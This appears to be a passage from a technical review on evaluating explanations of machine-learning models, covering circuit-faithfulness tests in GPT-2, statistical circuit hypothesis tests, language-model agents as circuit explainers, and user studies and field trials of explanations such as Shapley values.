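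The metric can also miss components. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names. A component that makes names more likely in general could raise both names' logits equally, which would raise the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference. A search that keeps only what raises the logit difference would also discard the heads that lower it, even though they are part of how the model behaves.

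Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The circuit recovers 80% of the total (4 out of 5), but the average of its two percentages, 50% and 200%, is 125%. Wang and colleagues compared totals. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher figures for the same circuit. Other reasonable changes to the test, such as replacing connections instead of whole heads, could push the score above 100%. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so its 87% shouldn't be read as the figure for a typical prompt.

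Researchers also choose between removing a signal from an ordinary run and restoring it to an altered one. Restoring works better when either of two components is enough, as with A and B in the toy network, and removing works better when the network needs both. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. Removing either component's signal breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron's signal is enough to bring it back, because that signal already includes the head's effect. Restoring only the head's signal does nothing, so a researcher who only restored signals would miss the head.

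### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers replace everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. It is minimal if every part is needed. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that restoring the circuit's signals brings the behaviour back, that removing them destroys it, that a simpler replacement preserves it, and that these results hold on new examples.

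Because a circuit can be sufficient without being complete, Wang and colleagues also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike to damage. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the toy network, let C contain only A, and remove A from both. The circuit then fails while the model still works, which reveals that something is missing.

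Their 26-head circuit has too many subsets to test them all. It did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete by their own standard. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer was even less complete, but its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so a test of sufficiency alone would have favoured it.

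To test minimality, they looked for a set K of other heads for each head, such that removing K made that head matter. Every head could change the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total, which is a low threshold.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treated a circuit as a set of connections and applied five tests to it, the first three deliberately strict.

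| Test | What a good circuit should do | Result for the 2022 circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on about half the prompts | Fail |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the network with scores unrelated to the full model's | Fail |
| Minimality | Contain only connections that matter more than randomly added ones | Fail |
| Sufficiency | Match the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do | Pass, even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections |
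| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits of the same size | Pass |

The minimality test needs examples of connections that don't matter. Shi and colleagues made them by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new connections and recording how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times. An original connection counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't change the score clearly more than removing the added ones did. They could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on how well it matched the model.

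The sufficiency test compared the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of them for us to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it beats more than 90% of such circuits. The random circuits serve the same purpose as the null models used to test probes.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three strict tests, which suggests it is possible to pass them. Of the four circuits researchers had found in trained models, one passed two of the strict tests, one passed only minimality, and two passed none. The two that passed at least one strict test came from very small models.

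The verdicts depend on how each test defines success. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit must outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that reached 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail because it would never outscore the model. A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test because there are too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens.

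The amount of damage in a removal test is weak evidence for a circuit unless the circuit is also tested for sufficiency. In GPT-2 small, replacing the signals in every connection with signals from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit.

### Why backup components hide an effect

Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit difference, and removing it leads other heads to add 2.1 points more than before. The measured drop is only 0.9, so the head looks much less important than it is. This compensation, a partial form of overdetermination, is 70% of the head's contribution, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study that found roughly the same amount.

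Researchers can look for hidden components by removing several suspected components together, or by removing the known ones and then repeating the patching on the rest, as Wang and colleagues did. They suggested that GPT-2 had developed backup components because training randomly switched off parts of the model.

A newer explanation is that the backups were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much other components contributed to the right answer.

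A true backup would do nothing until the signal fell far enough, and then switch on. Most components changed steadily instead, following a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, 1 in an ordinary run and 0 when the signal is deleted. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −0.5 in an ordinary run, +0.25 at half strength and +1 with no signal. This component counteracts the signal whenever the signal is present, and its γ never changes. An experimenter who only deleted the signal would see the contribution rise by 1.5 and might wrongly conclude that the component had started compensating for the deletion.

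Of the 81 components testable this way, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well. In the 2022 circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven already opposed the signal before anything was removed. The other three may still be true backups, and a gentle curve might fit as well as a line. But one deletion isn't enough to distinguish a backup from a permanent opponent, so showing that a component switches on requires measurements at several signal strengths.

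### New prompts and retrained models

The model usually gets the answer right even when both names appear twice, although the 2022 procedure implies that it would have no way to choose between them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the circuit could explain these correct answers.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
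|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. In the original prompts, only John appears twice, so the circuit's repetition-detecting heads receive information only from the second "John". The test replaces every connection outside the circuit with an average. On the new prompts, this removes the information that Mary is also repeated, which the full model still has, and leaves John as the only name to rule out.

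Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found every head from the original circuit, plus some extra connections. The list of heads therefore generalized better than the three-step description of what they do. Researchers should test the list and the description separately, because finding the same heads on new prompts doesn't show that they follow the same procedure.

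Larger models also have more than one way to produce the behaviour. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed a small part of the activations at the second mention of the giver, at the last word, or at both. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, five models scored 0.72 to 0.97 with one part removed and at most 0.55 with both removed. Removing a larger part at a single position broke the behaviour in some of the models, so even this result depends on how much the experimenter removes.

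The size of a circuit depends on the criterion and on the training run. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that would pass a threshold on its own measure. GPT-2 small needed three heads at a threshold of 0.9, and the smallest set found at 0.95 had four. Five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, needed only two or three at 0.95. These results don't contradict the 26-head circuit from 2022, because Wang and colleagues also wanted to include backup and opposing heads. But a claim about "the circuit for this behaviour" is incomplete unless it specifies the model and the criterion.

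### Language-model agents as circuit explainers

Software can now search for a circuit, but people still do most of the work of describing its parts. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether agents could take over this step. Their system, HyVE, receives a circuit that someone has already found, together with examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It studies one component at a time:

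1. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activations or attention patterns, then summarises the results.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It writes a validation plan that states a prediction, the activations to change, and which results would support or refute the hypothesis.
4. It runs the test and decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.
5. If not, it adds the refuted claim to its notes and proposes another hypothesis, up to a limit of three.

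HyVE then gives each component one of five labels, describes its role in words and infers what the whole circuit does. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

Famous circuits make a poor test of such agents because a model can recall published findings about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the 2022 circuit from memory, including the index numbers of individual heads. GPT-5 also wrongly credited the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Khan and colleagues therefore used 84 small networks trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, with 163 components in total. The programs specify what each component should do.

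| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right label | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Circuits with the right overall task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code runs that finished without an error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The accuracy on labels is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components share one label, for components that convert one value into another. An agent that always chose that label would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best average score was well short of 1. Two language models scored the descriptions and overall tasks, and Khan and colleagues used the lower of their two scores. On a sample, these scores agreed well with people's.

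Most failures came after the agents had proposed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but their validation plans were weaker and often tested only part of the claim. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining earlier words, but its plan never tested whether the component combined them. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half its code runs failed, often because of simple programming mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code failed less often, but its plans were weaker. Newer models may make fewer coding errors, but that wouldn't correct a plan that tests the wrong thing.

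Skipping validation lowered the share of overall tasks identified correctly by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude and three or less for the others. Many first guesses were therefore right, but without a test nobody can tell which ones. On a set of 31 circuits, Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running the same Claude model, identified as many tasks as HyVE did. But it intervened on the network for only 15 circuits. For 12 it relied on observation alone, and for the other four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

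Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers, taken from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human judges rated HyVE's descriptions of ten components.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which did best at identifying tasks in the small networks, often mistook a signal that matched the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on results from small artificial networks. Khan and colleagues conclude that, for now, agents are useful as assistants that propose roles and design tests, and that people should be able to see every experiment that failed or didn't finish.

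### Judging the work by practical tasks

Sharkey and colleagues argue that validation is still weak in this field and that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They list stronger tests, such as whether a description predicts the effect of a new intervention, explains an unusual failure, or lets someone build a replacement for part of the network by hand. Benchmarks with known answers help, but the networks in them are usually small. The field also has no shared set of models to study, as biologists have fruit flies, so researchers can't easily check one another's results. Because researchers tend to choose behaviours that are easy to define, their successes may be poor evidence of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary one.

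Some researchers are starting to judge explanations by their practical results, an approach Joshi and colleagues call "pragmatic interpretability". Under this approach, whether a circuit has exactly the right 26 heads matters less than whether knowing about them helps someone predict a failure, remove an unwanted behaviour or monitor a model in use.

Practical results still need to be compared fairly with what other methods achieve. Sharkey and colleagues report that few studies compare interpretability tools with the best alternatives on tasks that weren't chosen to favour the tools, and that the tools haven't been consistently useful in the studies that do. The 2022 circuit led to prompts that made GPT-2 small fail, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found those prompts without the circuit. Researchers could test its usefulness directly by giving two groups the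 same model and the same amount of time, showing only one group the circuit, and counting how many kinds of failure each group finds.

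## Testing whether people read the explanation correctly and do better with it

People may misunderstand an explanation that accurately describes the model, or understand it and still make no better decisions. A quiz about the explanation can detect misunderstanding. Testing whether the explanation improves decisions requires a task with right and wrong answers, and a comparison group that does the task without the explanation.

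### How readers go wrong

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research and identifies three ways an explanation can fail its reader even when the prediction is right and the explanation is faithful.

- A mismatch occurs when the explanation is the wrong kind for the reader's need. In a workshop on an AI diagnosis tool, many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature scores the tool gave them.
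- A counterintuitive explanation contradicts what an expert already knows. Research on insurance fraud found that this can make experts doubt a correct prediction.
- A biased inference comes from a mental shortcut. For example, people find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones, give extra weight to negative information, and may judge a whole system by the first predictions they see.

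Each type needs a different remedy. A mismatch calls for another method. Biased inferences may be reduced by changing which predictions new users see first. Counterintuitive explanations need more care, because they may have exposed a real fault. Some researchers build experts' knowledge into the explanation so that it fits the experts' expectations. Doing this with the pneumonia model could have hidden the link between asthma and lower risk that revealed the error.

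### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

People also draw conclusions about things an explanation doesn't cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of models that predict the risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough that the explanations were certain to be accurate, so any mistakes came from how participants read them.

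Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of its two statements. For example, one explanation was a chart of how the prediction changes with glucose and body mass index. Participants could tell from it whether raising a person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction, but not whether glucose and body mass index were the most influential of the seven measurements, because the chart held the other five constant.

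Participants correctly judged what the explanation showed in 85% of cases for the chart, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for the model's own structure. They did much worse at recognising statements that the explanation couldn't settle. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

The paper concludes that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from only four kinds of explanation, with one statement of each sort for each kind. In the main statistical analysis, the chart and feature importance also did not differ significantly from the model's structure on the unanswerable statements. The evidence is clearer that participants who understood what the explanations showed were no better than others at recognising what they left out. For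 feature importance and the model's structure, participants who got the unanswerable statement wrong were more confident than those who got it right, so asking readers whether they are sure won't reveal the problem.

The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* suggest how these misreadings arise. Xuan and colleagues asked nine people with no training in machine learning to study a neural network's score for someone who wanted a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations in turn: feature importance, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change with each feature. For each explanation, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value helped or hurt the score, what would happen to the score if that value rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50.

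No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely said so. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked the features by the size or shape of their curves. Four used a feature's importance score to predict what would happen if its value rose, the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. The paper calls such explanations "leaky", by analogy with software that people can't use correctly without knowing the inner details it is supposed to hide.

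Participants who saw all three explanations together had every answer on the screen, but they tended to rely on a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm it. One participant ranked the features by their curves, found a similar ranking in the importance chart, and took the agreement as evidence that curves can show importance.

The revised assistant reduced such misreadings. It points out what the current explanation can't answer before supplying one that can. In its online test, the 316 participants practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without assistance. Six couldn't be answered from the explanation shown, and the table gives the share of these that participants recognised as unanswerable.

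| Help during practice | Feature importance | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note about the explanation | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| An assistant that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| An assistant that explains the limits and supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with an assistant spent six or seven minutes using it, and this extra practice may explain part of their improvement. It is less likely to explain the difference between the two assistants, whose users practised for similar lengths of time. Participants also answered more of the answerable questions correctly, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell". For feature importance, correct answers to these questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the full assistant. People who had used the full assistant still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

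A bank can use the same kind of quiz before sending refusal letters. Suppose a letter says that, compared with an average applicant, the reader lost 20 points for income and 10 for her balance. A tester could ask which factor lowered her score more, whether an extra $10,000 in savings would get her the loan, and whether income matters most for every applicant. Readers can answer only the first question from the letter. If most of them answer the other two anyway, the bank needs to state the letter's limits or add the missing information.

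### Three ways to test usefulness

Correct reading doesn't guarantee a better decision. The tests of usefulness below run from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Design | Who does the task | Comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | A program | The case and prediction without an explanation; explanations swapped between cases | Correct answers |
| Controlled study | People judging models with known flaws | No AI; the prediction alone; a placebo explanation | Correct decisions, wrong outputs detected, false alarms, time, reliance |
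| Field trial | Staff doing their ordinary work | The usual workflow with the prediction alone | Correct decisions, time, how often staff overrule right and wrong outputs |

### Simulated users

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the reader with a program that learns a task from examples. For each kind of explanation, the program trains on cases with known answers and then tries new cases. If it does better with an explanation than without one, the explanation contains information that helps with the task.

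The paper compared the program with people on three tasks. Each task had 80 participants, 20 for each explanation setting. They practised on 15 cases, with feedback after every five, and then judged 15 more without feedback. The program did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't. But groups of 20 can confirm only large differences. Even if everyone were equally able and about 70% accurate, two groups would have to differ by more than seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

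A simulated user is best for deciding which explanations are worth testing on people. A high score doesn't show that an explanation will help people, because a program can use a pattern across 50 feature scores that no person would notice. A low score can also mislead if the task requires background knowledge that people have and the program lacks. The curve linking asthma to lower risk alarmed researchers who knew about asthma, but a program trained only on the hospital's records would have no basis for flagging it.

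Language models have some of that background knowledge. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used 14 models that can read both text and images as stand-ins for people in five explanation studies. A team choosing between explanations mainly needs the stand-in to rank them correctly, which it can do even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people get 70% right with explanation A and 65% with B. A model that scores 15 points too high on both gets 85% and 80%, so it still ranks A first. If it scores 5 points too high on A but 15 too high on B, it gets 75% and 80% and wrongly ranks B first. The ranking is correct if the errors for the two explanations differ by less than the gap between people's scores, so explanations with similar scores are the hardest to rank without testing people.

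*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also do the task without using the explanation. A model asked to predict another model's answer to a factual question may just answer the question. To detect this, a tester can swap the explanations between cases. If the predicting model scores 80% with no explanation and 85% with either the right explanation or a swapped one, the improvement doesn't come from the explanation's information about the case.

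### Controlled studies with known flaws

In a controlled study, people judge models that the experimenter has trained, some with a planted fault and some without. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to groups. One group sees the predictions with explanations and another sees only the predictions, so the difference between their results measures what the explanations add. A further group works without any AI, to check whether people do better alone.

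Another group should see a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but gives no useful information about the case. It can be, for example, an explanation that belongs to another case. The placebo matters because studies cited by Bove and colleagues found that having an explanation raises people's trust regardless of its quality.

The following invented results show why counting correct decisions isn't enough. Each group judges 100 cases, and the model gets 80 of them right. There are only two possible decisions, so anyone who rejects a wrong output decides correctly.

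| What people see | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Prediction and placebo | 76 | 15 | 81 |
| Prediction and explanation A | 78 | 14 | 84 |
| Prediction and explanation B | 74 | 5 | 89 |

Explanation A raises the number of correct decisions from 82 to 84, but mostly by making people agree with the model more often. They accept four more wrong outputs than with the prediction alone, almost as many as with the placebo. Explanation B helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. A study has to measure reliance separately for right and wrong outputs to distinguish these two effects.

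If the task is to find faulty models, the study should also count how often people mistake a sound model for a faulty one. How long people take is also worth recording, because an explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be useful if it helps them work faster.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which examines language models' explanations of their own answers, recruited 28 student volunteers, only two of whom reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. Such a sample suits a study of ordinary educated users but would reveal little about radiologists or fraud investigators.

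Many studies instead measure whether people like an explanation or trust the model more because of it. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it, and in a study of flawed models it would suggest that the explanation did harm. Satisfaction can also fall as understanding rises. In the online test of the credit-card explanations, people whose assistant explained only the limits of feature importance were better at recognising unanswerable questions than people who had just the note. But they rated the explanation lower for detail, probably because they knew what was missing. A team choosing by satisfaction would therefore have picked the note alone, which people misunderstood more often.

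### An audit of Shapley values and their benchmarks

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the benchmark scores used to compare explanations predict how people respond to those explanations. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features, including the marginal and conditional versions, which scored the copied feature 0 and 0.25, respectively.

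Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets about health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and the details of the person or transaction. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with a short written reason for each. The display looked the same for every version, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

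No version measurably improved accuracy. The version with the highest estimate, which draws each missing feature independently, multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 1.19 (95% interval about 0.8 to 1.7). If people were 80% accurate without an explanation, that interval would mean an accuracy of about 77% to 87% with one, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. No version reliably saved time either, and one that replaces missing features with zeros made a typical review about 16% slower.

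Three versions, including the conditional one, did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating, by 49% to 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine. They infer this risk from the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often people accepted wrong scores.

To produce the explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate each version's Shapley values, then checked the estimates against a slower, more exact calculation. For the two versions that raised confidence most, the estimates had the correct top feature in only 53% and 63% of cases, compared with 80% to 90% for the others. With only eight versions, this link between higher confidence and less accurate estimates may be a coincidence, but it is another reason not to treat confidence as a sign of quality.

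The benchmarks predicted people's reactions poorly. The version people found least clear did best on a common benchmark that removes features in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another version had the most concentrated scores and did best when features were added back in order of importance, but it also confused people. In an analysis of individual cases, no benchmark was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and more concentrated scores were associated with lower confidence.

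This analysis tested whether benchmarks predict clarity and confidence, not accuracy. No version measurably changed accuracy, so a benchmark had little variation to predict. The benchmarks also assessed the scores for all the features, up to 54 in the fraud data, while participants saw only the top four. The audit is good evidence against replacing user studies with benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether benchmarks could predict better decisions where explanations do help.

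### Trials in real work

The audit took place under controlled conditions, so it couldn't show what happens as people get used to an explanation or workplace habits change. A field trial can show this by randomly assigning staff, teams or cases to receive either the prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation, then tracking the results in ordinary work. A placebo explanation could mislead staff about real patients or customers, so comparing against one belongs in a controlled study.

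Field trials need many more decisions than a controlled study might suggest. Suppose a bank wants to detect a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 84%. It needs about 1,440 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But decisions by the same loan officer are not independent, because some officers are better than others. If each officer makes m decisions, and the correlation between an officer's decisions is ρ, the bank has to multiply the number by

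1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The bank then needs about 5,000 decisions, or 100 officers, in each group. Giving every officer explanations for a random half of their cases would require fewer officers, but what they learn from the explanations could affect how they handle the other half.

Establishing the right answer is also harder outside a laboratory. The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. It may have to rely on people who haven't seen the explanation to do a second review of a random sample of refusals.

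Recent reviews of medical AI found little testing of this kind. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of models for chronic kidney disease. Only 16 reported any explanation method, and none of these comprehensively tested the explanations with clinicians. Two other studies compared a model with clinicians' or experts' judgement, but neither used an explanation method. Doctors would have learned little from many of the explanations. Most of the models identified existing disease instead of predicting it, and the explanations often highlighted measurements such as creatinine, which doctors already use to diagnose it.

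Explanations are much more common in research on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, than in research on kidney disease, where about 9% of studies used an explanation method. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) found explanations in 64 of 75 sepsis studies of intensive care patients (85%). These were usually rankings of features made after training, and few studies connected them to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. Only three of the 75 evaluated a model prospectively, meaning on patients followed forward in time. Testing in use was also rare in the kidney disease studies.

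Both reviews cover papers about prediction models, so they could have missed separate experiments on how clinicians use explanations. A trial of explanations would also be premature for many of these models, because it can't make an unreliable prediction safe to use. Suleiman and colleagues judged that 164 of the 169 kidney studies had a high risk of bias in how they evaluated the model.

### The case for testing only usefulness

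Some people would judge explanations by usefulness alone, because the purpose of an explanation is to help someone do something. On this view, an explanation that helps is good enough, and one that doesn't is wasted effort, however accurate it is. The Shapley audit supports part of this argument, because even its versions that named the same top feature as the exact calculation in nine cases out of ten didn't measurably improve decisions.

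The main reply is that a result can look useful by chance or for the wrong reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat explanations as estimates, test them against explicit alternatives and state the uncertainty. It makes sense to treat the benefit measured in a user study the same way. A team that runs independent tests of ten useless explanations at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to help. Even a real improvement may come from people slowing down to read, which a comparison with a placebo explanation would reveal.

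The benefit of a placebo explanation may depend on conditions that later change, which matters even to someone who cares only about whether it improves decisions. In the invented study, explanation A raised correct decisions from 82 to 84 in 100 because it led people to agree more often with a model that was usually right. If the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% and people kept accepting right and wrong outputs at the same rates, they would make 74 correct decisions in 100 with the prediction alone and about 70 with explanation A. Researchers could not have foreseen this harm from the original study unless it had measured reliance on wrong outputs.

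Some readers are also entitled to an accurate explanation whether or not it helps them. Regulation B requires a lender to tell a refused applicant which factors it actually used. An invented reason would break this rule even if it led the applicant to save more and eventually get a loan.

When an explanation is meant to improve decisions, the final test should be whether it does, but this test works best after a check that the explanation is faithful to the model. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first because developers can do it without recruiting users. Checking first also makes a disappointing user study easier to interpret, because the team can then look for the fault in the choice of question, the presentation or the task.

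## Revising, stopping and reporting

When an explanation fails a check, someone has to work out which step to repeat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, each requiring a different repair.

| Kind of failure | Sign | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The answer changes with a new sample or random seed, and changes less as the sample grows | Use more data or seeds, or correct for the number of tests | Two small samples of past applicants rank income and balance in opposite orders |
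| Poor best fit | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind gets many answers wrong, however much data there is | Allow a richer kind of explanation | No minimum balance reproduces all four loan decisions |
| Several equally good explanations | Repeated searches find different explanations that fit equally well | Run an intervention on which they disagree, or report all of them | Three circuits reproduce the toy network's outputs |
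| Mismatch | The number is stable, but the claim could be false without changing it | Compute the right quantity, or narrow the claim | Editing damage, not the missing player, may explain some of the missed rackets |

Looking for a mismatch first makes sense, because if there is one, more data only gives a more precise answer to the wrong question. A result can also have both a mismatch and an estimation error. When sentiment was "found" in a network with random weights, the estimation error came from running too many tests without correcting for their number, and the mismatch was between what a probe can read and what the network computes.

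Some repairs cause a new problem. In the loan example, allowing rules about income fixed the poor fit, but more than one rule then matched all four decisions. Telling them apart requires another question. If at least one explanation fits perfectly, removing questions never reduces the number that fit perfectly.

The new question has to be one for which the candidate explanations predict different answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may rely on gender directly or use a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can only tell which one to act on by testing their different predictions about new kinds of text.

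These four kinds of failure concern whether an explanation is true of the model. If a true explanation doesn't help anyone do better, the problem may be the wording or the original question. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of the 34 respondents said they couldn't fit explanations into their workflows. One reason may be that readers differ in what they can change. Unlike a developer, a doctor who uses the model usually can't correct the training data, so an explanation that points to a fault in the data gives the doctor little to act on.

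### How one answer raises the next question

Even a good explanation often leads its reader to ask something else. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) give rules for which explanations can usefully follow a given one. They sort explanations by subject (one case, the whole model or the data) and by what they show (which features matter, how the output changes with one feature, or how common each value is). For example, after seeing which features matter in one case, a user can look at how the output changes with one of them, or at which features matter across the whole model. Software can use these rules to work out the possible next steps in advance.

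Their example is a model that estimates footballers' market value from data for the video game FIFA 20. It values Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What affects Ronaldo's estimate most? | Reactions and ball control raise it most, and only age lowers it |
| What if he were younger or older? | The estimate varies more than threefold with age |
| How many players are his age? | Few, since most are younger |
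| Does age affect other players' estimates in the same way? | Yes, the average estimate falls about fivefold with age if skills stay the same |
| How does value vary with age in the original data? | A chart of actual values by age, to compare with the model's curve |
| Which features matter most across all players? | Reactions, age and ball control |

Some of these questions check earlier answers. Because few players are Ronaldo's age, the model may be unreliable for players like him. The fivefold fall comes from changing each player's age while keeping his skills fixed, which creates teenagers with a veteran's skills. Hardly any such players exist, so the team needs the original data to see how value really varies with age.

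Baniecki and colleagues tested whether extra explanations help, using 30 people, mostly university students with some experience of machine learning. Participants judged whether a model had correctly predicted kidney injury in 12 hospital patients with COVID-19, and half of its predictions were wrong. They first saw one attribution chart, then also a curve for the most important feature, and finally a second attribution chart and another curve as well. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 63.6% and then 65.8%, while the share of confident answers rose from 23.1% to 29.4% and then 35.3%.

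Part of the improvement came from a drop in "I don't know" responses, which counted as incorrect and fell from 12.8% to 5.2% of the total. Among people who gave an answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look at the first chart. The researchers had picked the 12 patients for whom three experts agreed most about what the explanations showed, which probably made the explanations look more helpful than they would be on typical cases. Everyone saw the same sequence, so the study tested the effect of more explanations, not of letting people choose their own questions.

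More explanations didn't always help. For one patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% with the first curve, then fell to 33% with the last two explanations. Of the 21 participants who commented on possible problems, 15 warned that too many explanations could overload people. Adding an explanation when it can answer a reader's question is therefore better than showing everything at once.

### The danger of trying again

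Each revision gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass. As with repeated user studies, if ten false explanations each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one passes. The explanations are often variations on one another, so their chances are not independent. The chance that at least one passes could then be anywhere from 5%, if all ten always pass or fail together, to 50%, if no two ever pass together.

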